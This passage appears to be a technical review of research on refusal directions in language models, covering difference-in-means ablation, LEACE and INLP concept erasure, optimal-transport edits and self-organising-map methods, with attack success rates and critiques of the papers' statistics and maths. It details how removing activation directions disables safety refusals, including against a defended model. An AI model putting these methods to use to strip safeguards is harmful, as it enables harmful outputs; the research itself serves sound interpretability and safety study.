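The default Llama 2 prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues first suspected that this difference was the cause, so they gave the Llama 2 prompt to two edited Qwen models. The attack success rate hardly changed, at 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B model. They also tried 12 system prompts on the 7B models from both families. The rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). They suggest that Llama 2 models respond more strongly to system-level instructions.

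With its default prompt, the edited Llama 2 70B gave a harmful answer to only about 7 of the 159 requests. Something other than the ablated direction must have prevented the rest, so the direction is necessary for refusal only in a limited sense. The other cause could be a second route to refusal or the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions. The attack success rate can't distinguish between these, because it counts refusals, evasive answers and incoherent answers the same way.

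### Effects on other abilities

Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of knowledge, science, arithmetic and common sense. The average loss was below 1%, and most differences were small enough to be noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose scores fell by 6.3 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 2.0 on general knowledge. Yi 34B also lost a little over one point on two tests.

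Accuracy on TruthfulQA, however, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points and by about 3 on average. The falls are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version offered possible motives for secrecy. The direction therefore seems to contribute to some behaviour other than refusal in the narrow sense, such as correcting a user.

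Subtracting the full difference in means also stopped refusals, but it damaged the model more than ablation did. The team measured the damage by cross-entropy loss on each original model's own answers to harmless instructions. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. In Llama 3 8B, the loss was 0.195 before editing, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. Subtraction shifts the activations on harmless prompts as far as those on harmful ones, which pushes the harmless ones well outside their usual range.

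### Does the direction transfer between languages?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the English instructions into 13 other languages and tested newer models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 572 harmful prompts per language. Ablating the English direction substantially raised compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Ablating directions from German, Chinese or Thai, which the team tried on three models, raised compliance to nearly 90% or higher in every language in which the models normally refuse.

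This supports and extends the 2024 result, because removing a direction that stood only for English phrases such as "I'm sorry" would be unlikely to stop refusals in Thai. Wang and colleagues also found that the directions from different languages are nearly parallel, but this is weaker evidence that the directions represent only refusal. Every language used translations of the same prompts, so any difference in subject matter between the harmful and harmless groups would be the same in all 14 languages and could by itself make the directions parallel.

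The English refusal direction has less effect in a language where the model has barely learned to refuse. In Yoruba, the three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests before any edit. Adding the direction to Gemma 2 9B brought compliance down to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The team attributes weak refusal outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the activations. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart. English scored highest in each model. But in Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The team attributes the Yoruba score to a compact cluster of harmful prompts, so the score is a poor predictor of which languages are vulnerable.

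### Refusal when the model must pick a letter

Whether a model refuses a question can depend on the question's format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave each question to two models in both formats, once as multiple choice with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and once as an open question without the options. The models almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, even on questions that they refused most of the time in the open format.

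In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for often-refused open questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Ablating the direction reduced refusals of the open questions but left the probabilities of the answer letters in the multiple-choice form essentially unchanged. This supports the view that the direction affects refusal and not the model's knowledge of the answer.

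The result also complicates the 2024 picture because hazardous content doesn't reliably produce a large component along the refusal direction; the required answer format can keep it small. Epifantsev and colleagues varied the prompt and found that an instruction to give only a letter lowered the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Merely describing the task as multiple choice left it at 0.34 or more. They then disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusal, though disabling these heads restored only a small part of it.

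The cosine similarities alone would be weak evidence, because a change of format can alter activations for reasons unrelated to refusal. When the team computed the direction from a different dataset, even the open questions had similarities far below the 0.34 of the harmful reference prompts. The other model, Qwen3 8B, refused few questions and its similarities were all near zero, so the team treats that result as only suggestive. Disabling the heads did not restore refusal in this model.

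### Models that reason before they answer

All 13 models in the 2024 study began their replies immediately. Many newer models first write out a chain of thought, which gives refusal more places to arise. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablated difference-in-means directions in four open reasoning models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but less reliably than in the older chat models. Ablation also did more damage to other abilities than in the earlier study, with scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically falling by 5% to 30% of their original value. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that steering one reasoning model along a single direction reversed only 39% of refusals when the original chain of thought stayed in place, so the written reasoning can help sustain a refusal.

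Reblitz-Richardson tested ablation in OLMo-3, a recent model that answers directly. Ablation reduced the share of test requests the model refused from 25% to zero and hardly changed its moral judgements. That agrees with the 2024 study, although the refusal rate started low and had little room to fall. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, the chain of thought can lead the model into or out of a refusal, so there too the outcome depends partly on the written reasoning.

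## How many directions must be removed to erase a concept?

Researchers removed directions from representations of text several years before the refusal experiments, mainly to keep gender or race out of automated decisions. Much of this work used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found the main directions of the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed those directions from the vectors of neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this only hid the bias, because the information remained elsewhere in the vectors. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which recounts this history, proposed removing directions repeatedly until a classifier could no longer find the concept.

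### Iterative nullspace projection

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new classifier is trained on vectors with no component along the earlier directions, so its own direction is perpendicular to them. Removing the directions one after another (sequential projection) therefore gives the same result as removing the subspace they span at once (joint projection). The results can differ when the directions are not perpendicular.

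The team tested INLP on vectors for the 150,000 most common words in a standard set of embeddings. They labelled 7,500 words as male and 7,500 as female by how far each pointed along the direction "he" minus "she", and added 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly, as expected, because the labels came from a single direction. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy.

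Ten rounds of INLP lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand from pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

The number of rounds also depends on the classifier. In the earlier toy example, ablating the LDA direction left the group means 2.7 apart. If the activations are normally distributed, a new linear classifier would still be right about 67% of the time, so INLP would need a second round. Because the example has only two dimensions, that round would delete everything that was left. Ablating the difference in means takes only one round.

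### One projection instead of fourteen

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared the two approaches on the same word vectors. A single projection along the difference in means lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on male and female words to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. They explain that INLP's type of classifier bases its direction on the points at the outer edges of the two groups, regardless of where most points lie.

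The extra rounds did not remove more of the non-linear information either. After the single projection, the small neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy, slightly less than after 35 rounds of INLP. INLP also disturbed the rest of the space more. It changed 43 of 120 nearest neighbours (three for each of 40 random words), while the single projection changed 8.

INLP improved the correlation between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity more than the single projection did, but mostly because it removed more dimensions, not because it removed more gender information. INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while the single projection raised it to 0.385. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed their single projection with 34 random ones, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. A study that finds a larger effect from removing ten refusal directions than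 from removing one needs the same control.

### The LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. Let X be an activation, and let the label Z be 1 if the prompt has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A linear predictor computes b + w·X. These three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (a class that includes the one used in logistic regression).
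- The two groups have the same average activation.
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with Z.

Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex, so replacing each activation with its group's average does not raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time and makes a constant prediction, so the original predictor was no better than a constant one. Conversely, if a constant prediction is the best possible, no small change to the weights can lower the loss, and for the loss used in logistic regression this implies that the averages are equal.

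If a share p of the prompts has the property, the covariance is

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

For a yes-or-no concept Z, the covariance Cov(X, Z) is a single vector along the difference in means, s. An edit of the form x' = Ax + b changes the covariance to A Cov(X, Z), so it erases the concept exactly when As = 0. Deleting one direction is therefore enough, and that direction has to be s. A concept with k categories has at most k − 1 independent differences between its category means, so erasing it requires deleting at most k − 1 directions.

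The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose two groups are the same size. In the first, 90% of the points lie at 1 and 10% lie at −9. In the second, all the points lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression can learn nothing, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the points correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already identified this sensitivity to outliers as a weakness of the difference in means, although it caused no trouble in their experiments.

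### Why the least damaging projection is usually oblique

The condition As = 0 determines which direction the edit deletes, but not where the activations end up. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that satisfies the condition and moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. In their two-dimensional example, the label is +1 or −1. The first entry of the activation is also +1 or −1, chosen independently of the label, and the second entry is the first entry plus the label.

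| Label | Original activation | Plain ablation | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference in means is vertical. Plain ablation sets the second entry to zero, which erases both the label and the copy of the first entry contained in the second. LEACE keeps that copy by setting the second entry equal to the first, and its average squared change is half that of plain ablation. Both edits move points vertically. Plain ablation is an orthogonal projection because it moves them onto the horizontal axis, which is at a right angle to the movement, while LEACE is an oblique projection because it moves them onto a diagonal line.

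For a two-valued label, the LEACE formula simplifies to

x' = x − s (w·(x − μ))/(w·s), with w = Σ⁻¹s

where μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The vector w lies along the LDA direction. LEACE thus uses the LDA direction to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and the difference in means to subtract it. In the example, w·x is proportional to the second entry minus the first, which is exactly the label.

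If μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix, w equals s and the formula becomes plain ablation, the case Gaintseva and colleagues identified. The same happens under a weaker condition, when s lies along a principal axis of the activations and μ has no component along s. If μ does have one, LEACE resets activations along s to the overall average, whereas the affine variant of ablation resets them to the average of the comparison group.

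Some concepts lie close to a principal axis. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), the first principal component of embeddings of Swiss court summaries separated German from French, and applying LEACE merged the two clusters. Across the paper's tasks, LEACE worked better when the concept lay along such a dominant direction.

Unlike plain ablation, oblique projection can make activations longer, as when (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) in the example. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE throughout some models, activations at certain layers grew until the output was no longer a valid number. They stopped the growth by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection.

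### Erasing gender and parts of speech

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After they removed one direction from the final activations, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

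However, when the team retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. This is probably because the edit equalised the average activations of all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a linear classifier may fail to detect gender across a whole dataset but still detect it among nurses alone.

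The team then repeated an experiment from *Amnesic Probing*, which had used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. With 18 part-of-speech categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in each activation, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. Removal with INLP damaged word prediction most in the middle layers, while removal with LEACE damaged it most near the end of the network, so a researcher using only INLP could have been wrong about where the model uses part-of-speech information.

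Finally, they erased parts of speech at every layer of seven larger models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so they computed the edits in order, starting from the first layer. The table gives the prediction error for four of these models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The orthogonal method in the table, spectral attribute removal, is similar to LEACE but does not correct for the mean or for correlations between entries.

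| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | Guessing from token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing, so the damage must depend on which directions are removed. The orthogonal method did much more damage than LEACE, even though both removed the same number of directions. Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech if they had used only the orthogonal method.

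LEACE probably leads to an overestimate as well. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only its grammatical information should still do at least that well, so part of the increase in prediction error must come from more general damage.

### Why more directions could still help in a language model

The LEACE theorem implies that removing one direction should be enough to stop a linear classifier from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but the later layers of a language model are not linear. In the earlier example with separate detectors for violence and fraud, ablation left violent requests at (1, −1), fraudulent ones at (−1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), so the harmful and harmless averages coincide. The absolute difference between the two entries is still 2 for every harmful request and 0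 for every harmless one, so a layer with a simple non-linearity can tell them apart. Removing a second direction, along (1, −1), moves all three groups to the same point.

By the theorem, the number of directions is two if violence, fraud and harmlessness are separate categories. The number that must be removed to erase a concept therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides it.

For non-linear classifiers, there may be no fixed number of directions that must be removed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that these classifiers had steadily more difficulty recovering a concept as the edit preserved fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect against every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information, because a network could in principle hide a concept the way a cipher hides a message.

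The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of prompts used to compute the averages. The direction in the violence and fraud example came from equal numbers of violent and fraudulent requests. If 80% of the harmful requests are violent, their average is (2.6, 1.4), and ablating the old direction leaves (0.6, −0.6), so a linear classifier can partly detect harm again. Removing both directions would prevent this for any mixture of violent and fraudulent requests.

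A direction found at one layer may not erase a concept at every layer. Arditi and colleagues took one direction from one layer and ablated it at every layer, but the difference in means may point a different way at other layers, and the concept would then remain linearly detectable there. The effect of an edit also varies with depth. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used one-direction LEACE edits in BERT and measured how much they reduced the distance between pairs of inputs that differed in a concept. For negation, the distance shrank by about 3% in an early layer and 10% near the end, while random edits had almost no effect. Later layers may also rebuild information that an earlier edit removed.

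However, changing a model's behaviour may take less than erasing a concept. The theorem protects against any linear classifier, including one trained after the edit, but the model's later layers keep their original weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that if an edit shrinks components without deleting them, a newly trained linear classifier can compensate with larger weights. The later layers can't, so shrinking a refusal component to a tenth of its size might stop refusals while leaving the concept fully detectable. The number of directions needed to erase a concept therefore does not determine how many a researcher must remove to change a behaviour.

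### Matching the spread as well as the mean

If equal averages still leave differences that later layers can use, a researcher can try to match the spread of the activations too. *MANCE* (2026) does this when it follows LEACE with covariance matching before removing non-linear information. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, apply the idea to refusal. They treat harmful and harmless activations as two normal distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. Optimal transport gives the map that turns the first distribution into the second while moving the activations as little as possible:

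T(x) = μ₂ + A(x − μ₁)

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

In one dimension, A is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one. Suppose harmful activations have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and harmless ones a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An activation of 7, one standard deviation above the harmful mean, moves to 2, one standard deviation above the harmless mean. If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the map adds the same vector to every activation. In practice, the team matches the distributions only along a few principal components, because several hundred prompts are not enough to estimate a covariance matrix with thousands of rows.

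This edit does not erase the concept in the sense of the LEACE theorem. The model applies the map to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so with equal covariances, both groups move by the same vector and remain as far apart as before. The edit works by moving the activations for harmful requests to the region where the later layers normally receive activations for harmless ones.

Nanfack and colleagues compared two versions of the method with single-direction ablation in six Llama and Qwen models. The attack success rate averaged 67% for ablation and 82% for the stronger version, which improved on ablation by 4 to 11 percentage points in four models and by 18 and 37 points in the other two. The weaker version averaged 73% according to the paper's table, or 71% using the lower figure in the text for one model. It did worse than ablation in the largest model.

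The stronger version also did more damage to the models' ability to predict general text. Their perplexity, which rises as prediction gets worse, was between 6.4 and 9.2 before editing. Ablation raised it by at most 0.4, while the stronger version raised it by 0.6 to 6.7. Part of the stronger version's advantage may therefore come from making a larger edit.

The comparison doesn't show that matching covariance caused the improvement, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Optimal transport moves activations, while ablation deletes a component of them, and transport was applied at only one or two layers, while ablation was applied at all of them. A better control would add μ₂ − μ₁ at the same layers as transport, which matches the means without changing the covariance. In the model with the 37-point gain, matching one principal component worked almost as well as matching two, and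 matching more lowered the attack success rate and sharply increased perplexity. A single dimension was therefore enough to get nearly all of the gain over ablation in that model.

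## How do self-organising maps yield several directions?

Difference in means represents all the harmful prompts with one average activation. If different kinds of harmful request lie in different parts of activation space, as violence and fraud did in the earlier example, a researcher could compute several averages and get a direction from each. Self-organising maps, which Petrov used to extract one direction per category, are one way to do this. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) used such maps to find refusal directions and removed up to seven at a time. They call the map's reference vectors (or map units) "neurons", but these are not neurons of the language model.

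### The learning rule

Each map unit has a fixed place on the grid and a vector w in activation space, which training changes. One training step works as follows:

1. Pick a data point x at random.
2. Find the winner, which is the unit whose vector lies nearest to x.
3. Move every unit i toward x:

w_i ← w_i + α h_i (x − w_i)

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1 that usually shrinks during training. The neighbourhood function h_i is 1 for the winner and falls toward 0 for units farther from it on the grid.

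For example, suppose two adjacent units are at 1 and 6 on a line and a data point is at 8. The step size is 0.5, and the neighbourhood value is 0.2 for the unit that doesn't win. The unit at 6 is closer to the point, so it wins and covers half of its distance to the point, moving to 7. The other unit covers a tenth of its distance, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and moves from 1 to 1.7. Over many steps, the units settle where the data are dense. Because a winner's neighbours move towards the same point, units that are adjacent on the grid tend to end up close together in the data as well.

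### A map with one unit computes the mean

A single unit wins every time, so the rule becomes w ← w + α(x − w). If the step size is 1/t at step t, the unit always holds the average of the points it has received so far. With the data 2, 4 and 9 and a start at 0:

| Step | Data point | Step size | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 + (2 − 0) = 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 + (4 − 2)/2 = 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 1/3 | 3 + (9 − 3)/3 = 5 |

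The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. The starting point has no effect because the first step has size 1 and moves the unit all the way to the first data point. Training a one-unit map on harmful activations in this way and subtracting the harmless mean gives exactly the difference in means, which is therefore the one-unit case of the map method.

With a constant step size, the unit never settles completely, because each new point pulls it a little to one side. Piras and colleagues state a bound for this case:

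‖w_t − μ‖ ≤ (1 − α)^t ‖w_0 − μ‖ + ασ

where μ is the mean of the data and σ is their total variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This can't be right as printed, because the left side is a distance and the last term is a multiple of a squared distance. If one changed the unit of measurement from metres to centimetres, the left side would grow a hundredfold and the last term ten-thousandfold.

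The bound fails in a simple case. Suppose the data are −0.1 and 0.1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.01, and the unit starts at the mean with a step size of 0.1. After one step, the unit is 0.01 from the mean, which exceeds the bound of 0.001.

In the appendix to an extended version of the paper, Piras and colleagues derive the bound by treating the update as stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that reduces an average error by stepping along the error of one random example at a time. They then cite a theorem from Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023). Applied to this problem, the theorem gives

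E‖w_t − μ‖² ≤ (1 − α)^t ‖w_0 − μ‖² + 2ασ

where E stands for the average over random draws of the data. The printed version lost the average, the squares and a factor of 2. The paper's conclusion survives in a weaker form: a small enough step size brings the unit as close to the mean as one likes, on average and after enough steps. But the typical distance shrinks with the square root of the step size, so a step size 100 times smaller brings the unit only 10 times closer. Calculating the long-run average exactly for a step size of 0.01 gives a typical distance from the mean of about 7% of the data's own typical distance from it. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which use larger maps and a falling step size.

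### From map units to refusal directions

Piras and colleagues collected the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts at the last token, at one layer of each model, and trained a map of 16 units (4 by 4) on them. They also averaged the activations of 6,000 harmless prompts. Subtracting this harmless mean ν from each map unit gives 16 candidate directions:

r_i = w_i − ν

They used only one average for the harmless prompts because they found that those activations varied less than the activations for harmful prompts. Their figures don't support this for every model. In Llama 3 8B, the average distance from the group mean was 1.32 for harmless activations and 1.14 for harmful ones.

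The team next selected k of the 16 candidates, with k between two and seven. A judge model can score any set by the share of harmful validation requests that the language model answers once the set's directions are removed. Scoring every set would take too long, so the team used Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the scores of the sets it tries. It begins with random sets, builds a statistical model of which choices led to high scores, and uses it to propose the next sets. The team ran up to 512 trials for each value of k, then removed the best set's directions one after another at every layer.

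The search selects the set of directions whose removal gives the highest attack success. It omits the other conditions that Arditi and colleagues set, such as leaving predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. A set can therefore score highest because it removes refusal precisely or because it also removes other information that prevented an answer.

### Results on eight models

The test used the same benchmark of 159 harmful requests as the 2024 study. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and one of them, a version of Mistral 7B, was given extra training to disrupt its internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column shows the best result from any number of directions between two and seven.

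| Model | Unedited | One direction | Two directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 59.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 15.09 | 82.38 | 88.05 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.40 | 81.13 | 83.64 | 88.05 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.62 | 74.84 | 75.47 | 91.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.50 | 88.05 | 89.31 | 93.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.12 | 77.98 | 89.31 | 95.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.18 | 38.93 | 93.08 | 96.27 |
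| Mistral 7B, defended | 0.0 | 5.03 | 16.35 | 25.79 |

Removing several directions made every model answer more requests than removing only the difference in means, but the gain varied widely. Llama 3 8B answered 140 of the 159 requests with several directions removed and 24 with one removed. For Qwen 7B, the counts were 140 and 129. The paper's error margins, all below one percentage point, reflect variation between repeated judgements, not the limited number of prompts. With 159 prompts, the standard error of a single rate can reach 4 percentage points, so the gap of 11 prompts in Qwen 7B is only weak evidence of a difference.

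Some baselines also differ from those in the 2024 study, which may make the comparison less fair. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce that study's 22.6% for one direction in Llama 2 7B.

The gains from extra directions shrink quickly. Averaged over the eight models, the attack success rate changes with the number of directions as follows:

| Directions removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
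| Average rate (%) | 48 | 67 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 78 | 79 |

Most of the growth after the second direction comes from Llama 2 7B, whose rate rose from 7.5% with two directions to 59.11% with seven. The average for the other seven models rose only from 80.0% with three directions to 81.4% with seven. In the defended Mistral model, the rate peaked at five directions and then fell to 18.25% with seven. Part of the jump from one direction to two could come from choosing among the 16 candidates, because the single direction was the overall difference in means and not the best of them.

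A fall at higher numbers of directions may reflect a less thorough search rather than harm from the additional directions. Piras and colleagues ran a separate search for each number, so the best seven did not have to include the best five, and the number of possible selections grows much faster than the number of trials. They count 3,360 ordered selections for three directions and 43,680 for four. The same formula gives more than 57 million for seven, of which they tried 512.

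The size of the map also limits the search. With four directions in Llama 2 7B, the search reached 35.1% on validation prompts with a 3-by-3 map and 54.72% with the 4-by-4 map. The 54.72% figure is identical to the test result for five directions in the same model, so one of the two may be mislabelled. A 5-by-5 map did about as well as the 4-by-4 one with the same number of trials.

### What happens to the activations

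Piras and colleagues also measured how the edits changed the activations. In Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions reduced the average distance of harmful activations from their group mean from 5.85 to 1.25. They call this figure a variance, but it is an average distance. The distance between the harmful and harmless means fell from 8.82 to 2.18. They conclude that the edit compresses the harmful group and moves it toward the harmless one.

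Geometry partly explains this, since projecting two points onto a smaller space can't increase the distance between them. At the layer where the directions come from, any removal must therefore shrink these distances or leave them unchanged. The size of the decrease is more informative. Removing seven random directions from a space of thousands of dimensions would hardly change the spread, so the map directions must capture much of the variation among harmful prompts. We would expect this whether or not the variation has anything to do with refusal, because the directions are computed by spreading units over those prompts.

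In Llama 2 7B, the spread of the harmful group also shrank by a slightly larger proportion than the distance between the harmful and harmless means. That distance was 1.5 times the harmful spread before editing and 1.7 times afterwards. By this rough measure, the edit made the two groups no harder to tell apart, which counts against the idea that it works by making them indistinguishable. Llama 3 8B fits that idea better, since removing five directions lowered the ratio from 1.8 to 1.2.

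Across the different numbers of directions, lower harmful spread went with higher attack success in all eight models, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.98. Each correlation rests on only seven points, and Piras and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Both quantities also change as more directions go, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The figures for Llama 2 7B show how loosely they move together from one step to the next:

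| Directions removed | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 25.8 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| Harmful spread | 5.85 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

Removing the first two directions cut the spread by almost half but gained only 7.5 points, while removing the third barely changed the spread and gained another 18. In the defended Mistral model, removing two directions cut the spread from 17.11 to 1.48, yet the model still answered only 16% of the requests.

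Similarly, in Qwen 14B, removing two directions cut the distance between the means from 73.78 to 5.75, and removing more directions hardly changed it. The attack success rate rose from 75% to 92% as the number of directions grew, so something other than this distance must explain the rise.

### What a second direction removes

A subtraction shows what the extra directions contain. Take the directions from two map units, r₁ = w₁ − ν and r₂ = w₂ − ν. Removing both of them jointly removes every combination of them, including their difference:

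r₁ − r₂ = w₁ − w₂

Subtracting one of these directions from another cancels the harmless mean and leaves the difference between two places within the harmful group. Removing k linearly independent directions of this kind together therefore removes one contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and k − 1 differences among harmful prompts.

In the earlier example of violence and fraud, ablating the difference in means left a non-linear layer able to detect both kinds of harm. A two-unit map would place its units near the two harmful averages, (3, 1) and (1, 3). The difference between these averages is (2, −2), which lies along the second direction that had to be removed.

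But harmful prompts also differ in subject, length and tone, and a map trained on their activations will spread over those differences too. Removing w₁ − w₂ could therefore delete information about the subject of a request without affecting any separate trigger for refusal. The fall in spread fits either explanation. Piras and colleagues report attack success but no test of the models' other abilities. Such a test would help to distinguish the two explanations, because deleting subject information should worsen answers to ordinary questions on the same subjects, while deleting a second trigger should have little effect on other abilities.

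Most pairs of directions had a moderate or high cosine similarity, close to 1 in Qwen2.5 3B, though some fell to 0.17 in Llama 3 8B and a few in the defended Mistral model were almost perpendicular. Piras and colleagues take the similarity as evidence that refusal has several closely related facets. But subtracting the same harmless mean from every unit is enough to make the directions similar. With units at (3, 1) and (1, 3) and a harmless mean at (0, 0), the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the harmless mean moves to (−7, −7), the directions become (10, 8) and (8, 10), and their similarity rises to 0.98, although the difference between the units is still (2, −2). High similarity therefore mainly shows that the harmless mean is far from the units compared with the distances between them.

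### Sequential and joint projection

Because the map directions are not perpendicular, removing them one after another gives a different result from removing them together. For example, let x = (1, 1, 2) be an activation, and let u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.866, 0) be two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Removing u from x leaves (0, 1, 2). The component of this vector along v is 0.866, and subtracting 0.866 v leaves (−0.433, 0.25, 2). Removing v has reintroduced a component along u, because v points partly along u. Removing v first leaves (0.317, −0.183, 2), and then removing u leaves (0, −0.183, 2).

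Joint projection removes the whole plane that u and v span. One way is to make the directions perpendicular first. Subtracting v's component along u from v gives (0, 0.866, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) when scaled to unit length. Removing u and this new direction, in either order, leaves (0, 0, 2).

| Method | Result | Left along u | Left along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, u then v | (−0.433, 0.25, 2) | −0.433 | 0 |
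| Sequential, v then u | (0, −0.183, 2) | 0 | −0.158 |
| Joint | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

For any number of directions, let R be the matrix that has them as its columns. If none is a combination of the others, joint projection is

x' = x − R(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀx

where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. The middle factor (RᵀR)⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between the directions. For perpendicular unit vectors, it is the identity matrix.

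The algorithm in Piras and colleagues' paper projects out the directions sequentially, although their poster says the directions are ablated jointly. The difference matters most for very similar map directions, because a single sequential pass removes what they share but little of what distinguishes them. If u and v have a cosine similarity of 0.95, one pass leaves about 94% of an activation that lies along their difference, u − v, whereas joint projection leaves none of it.

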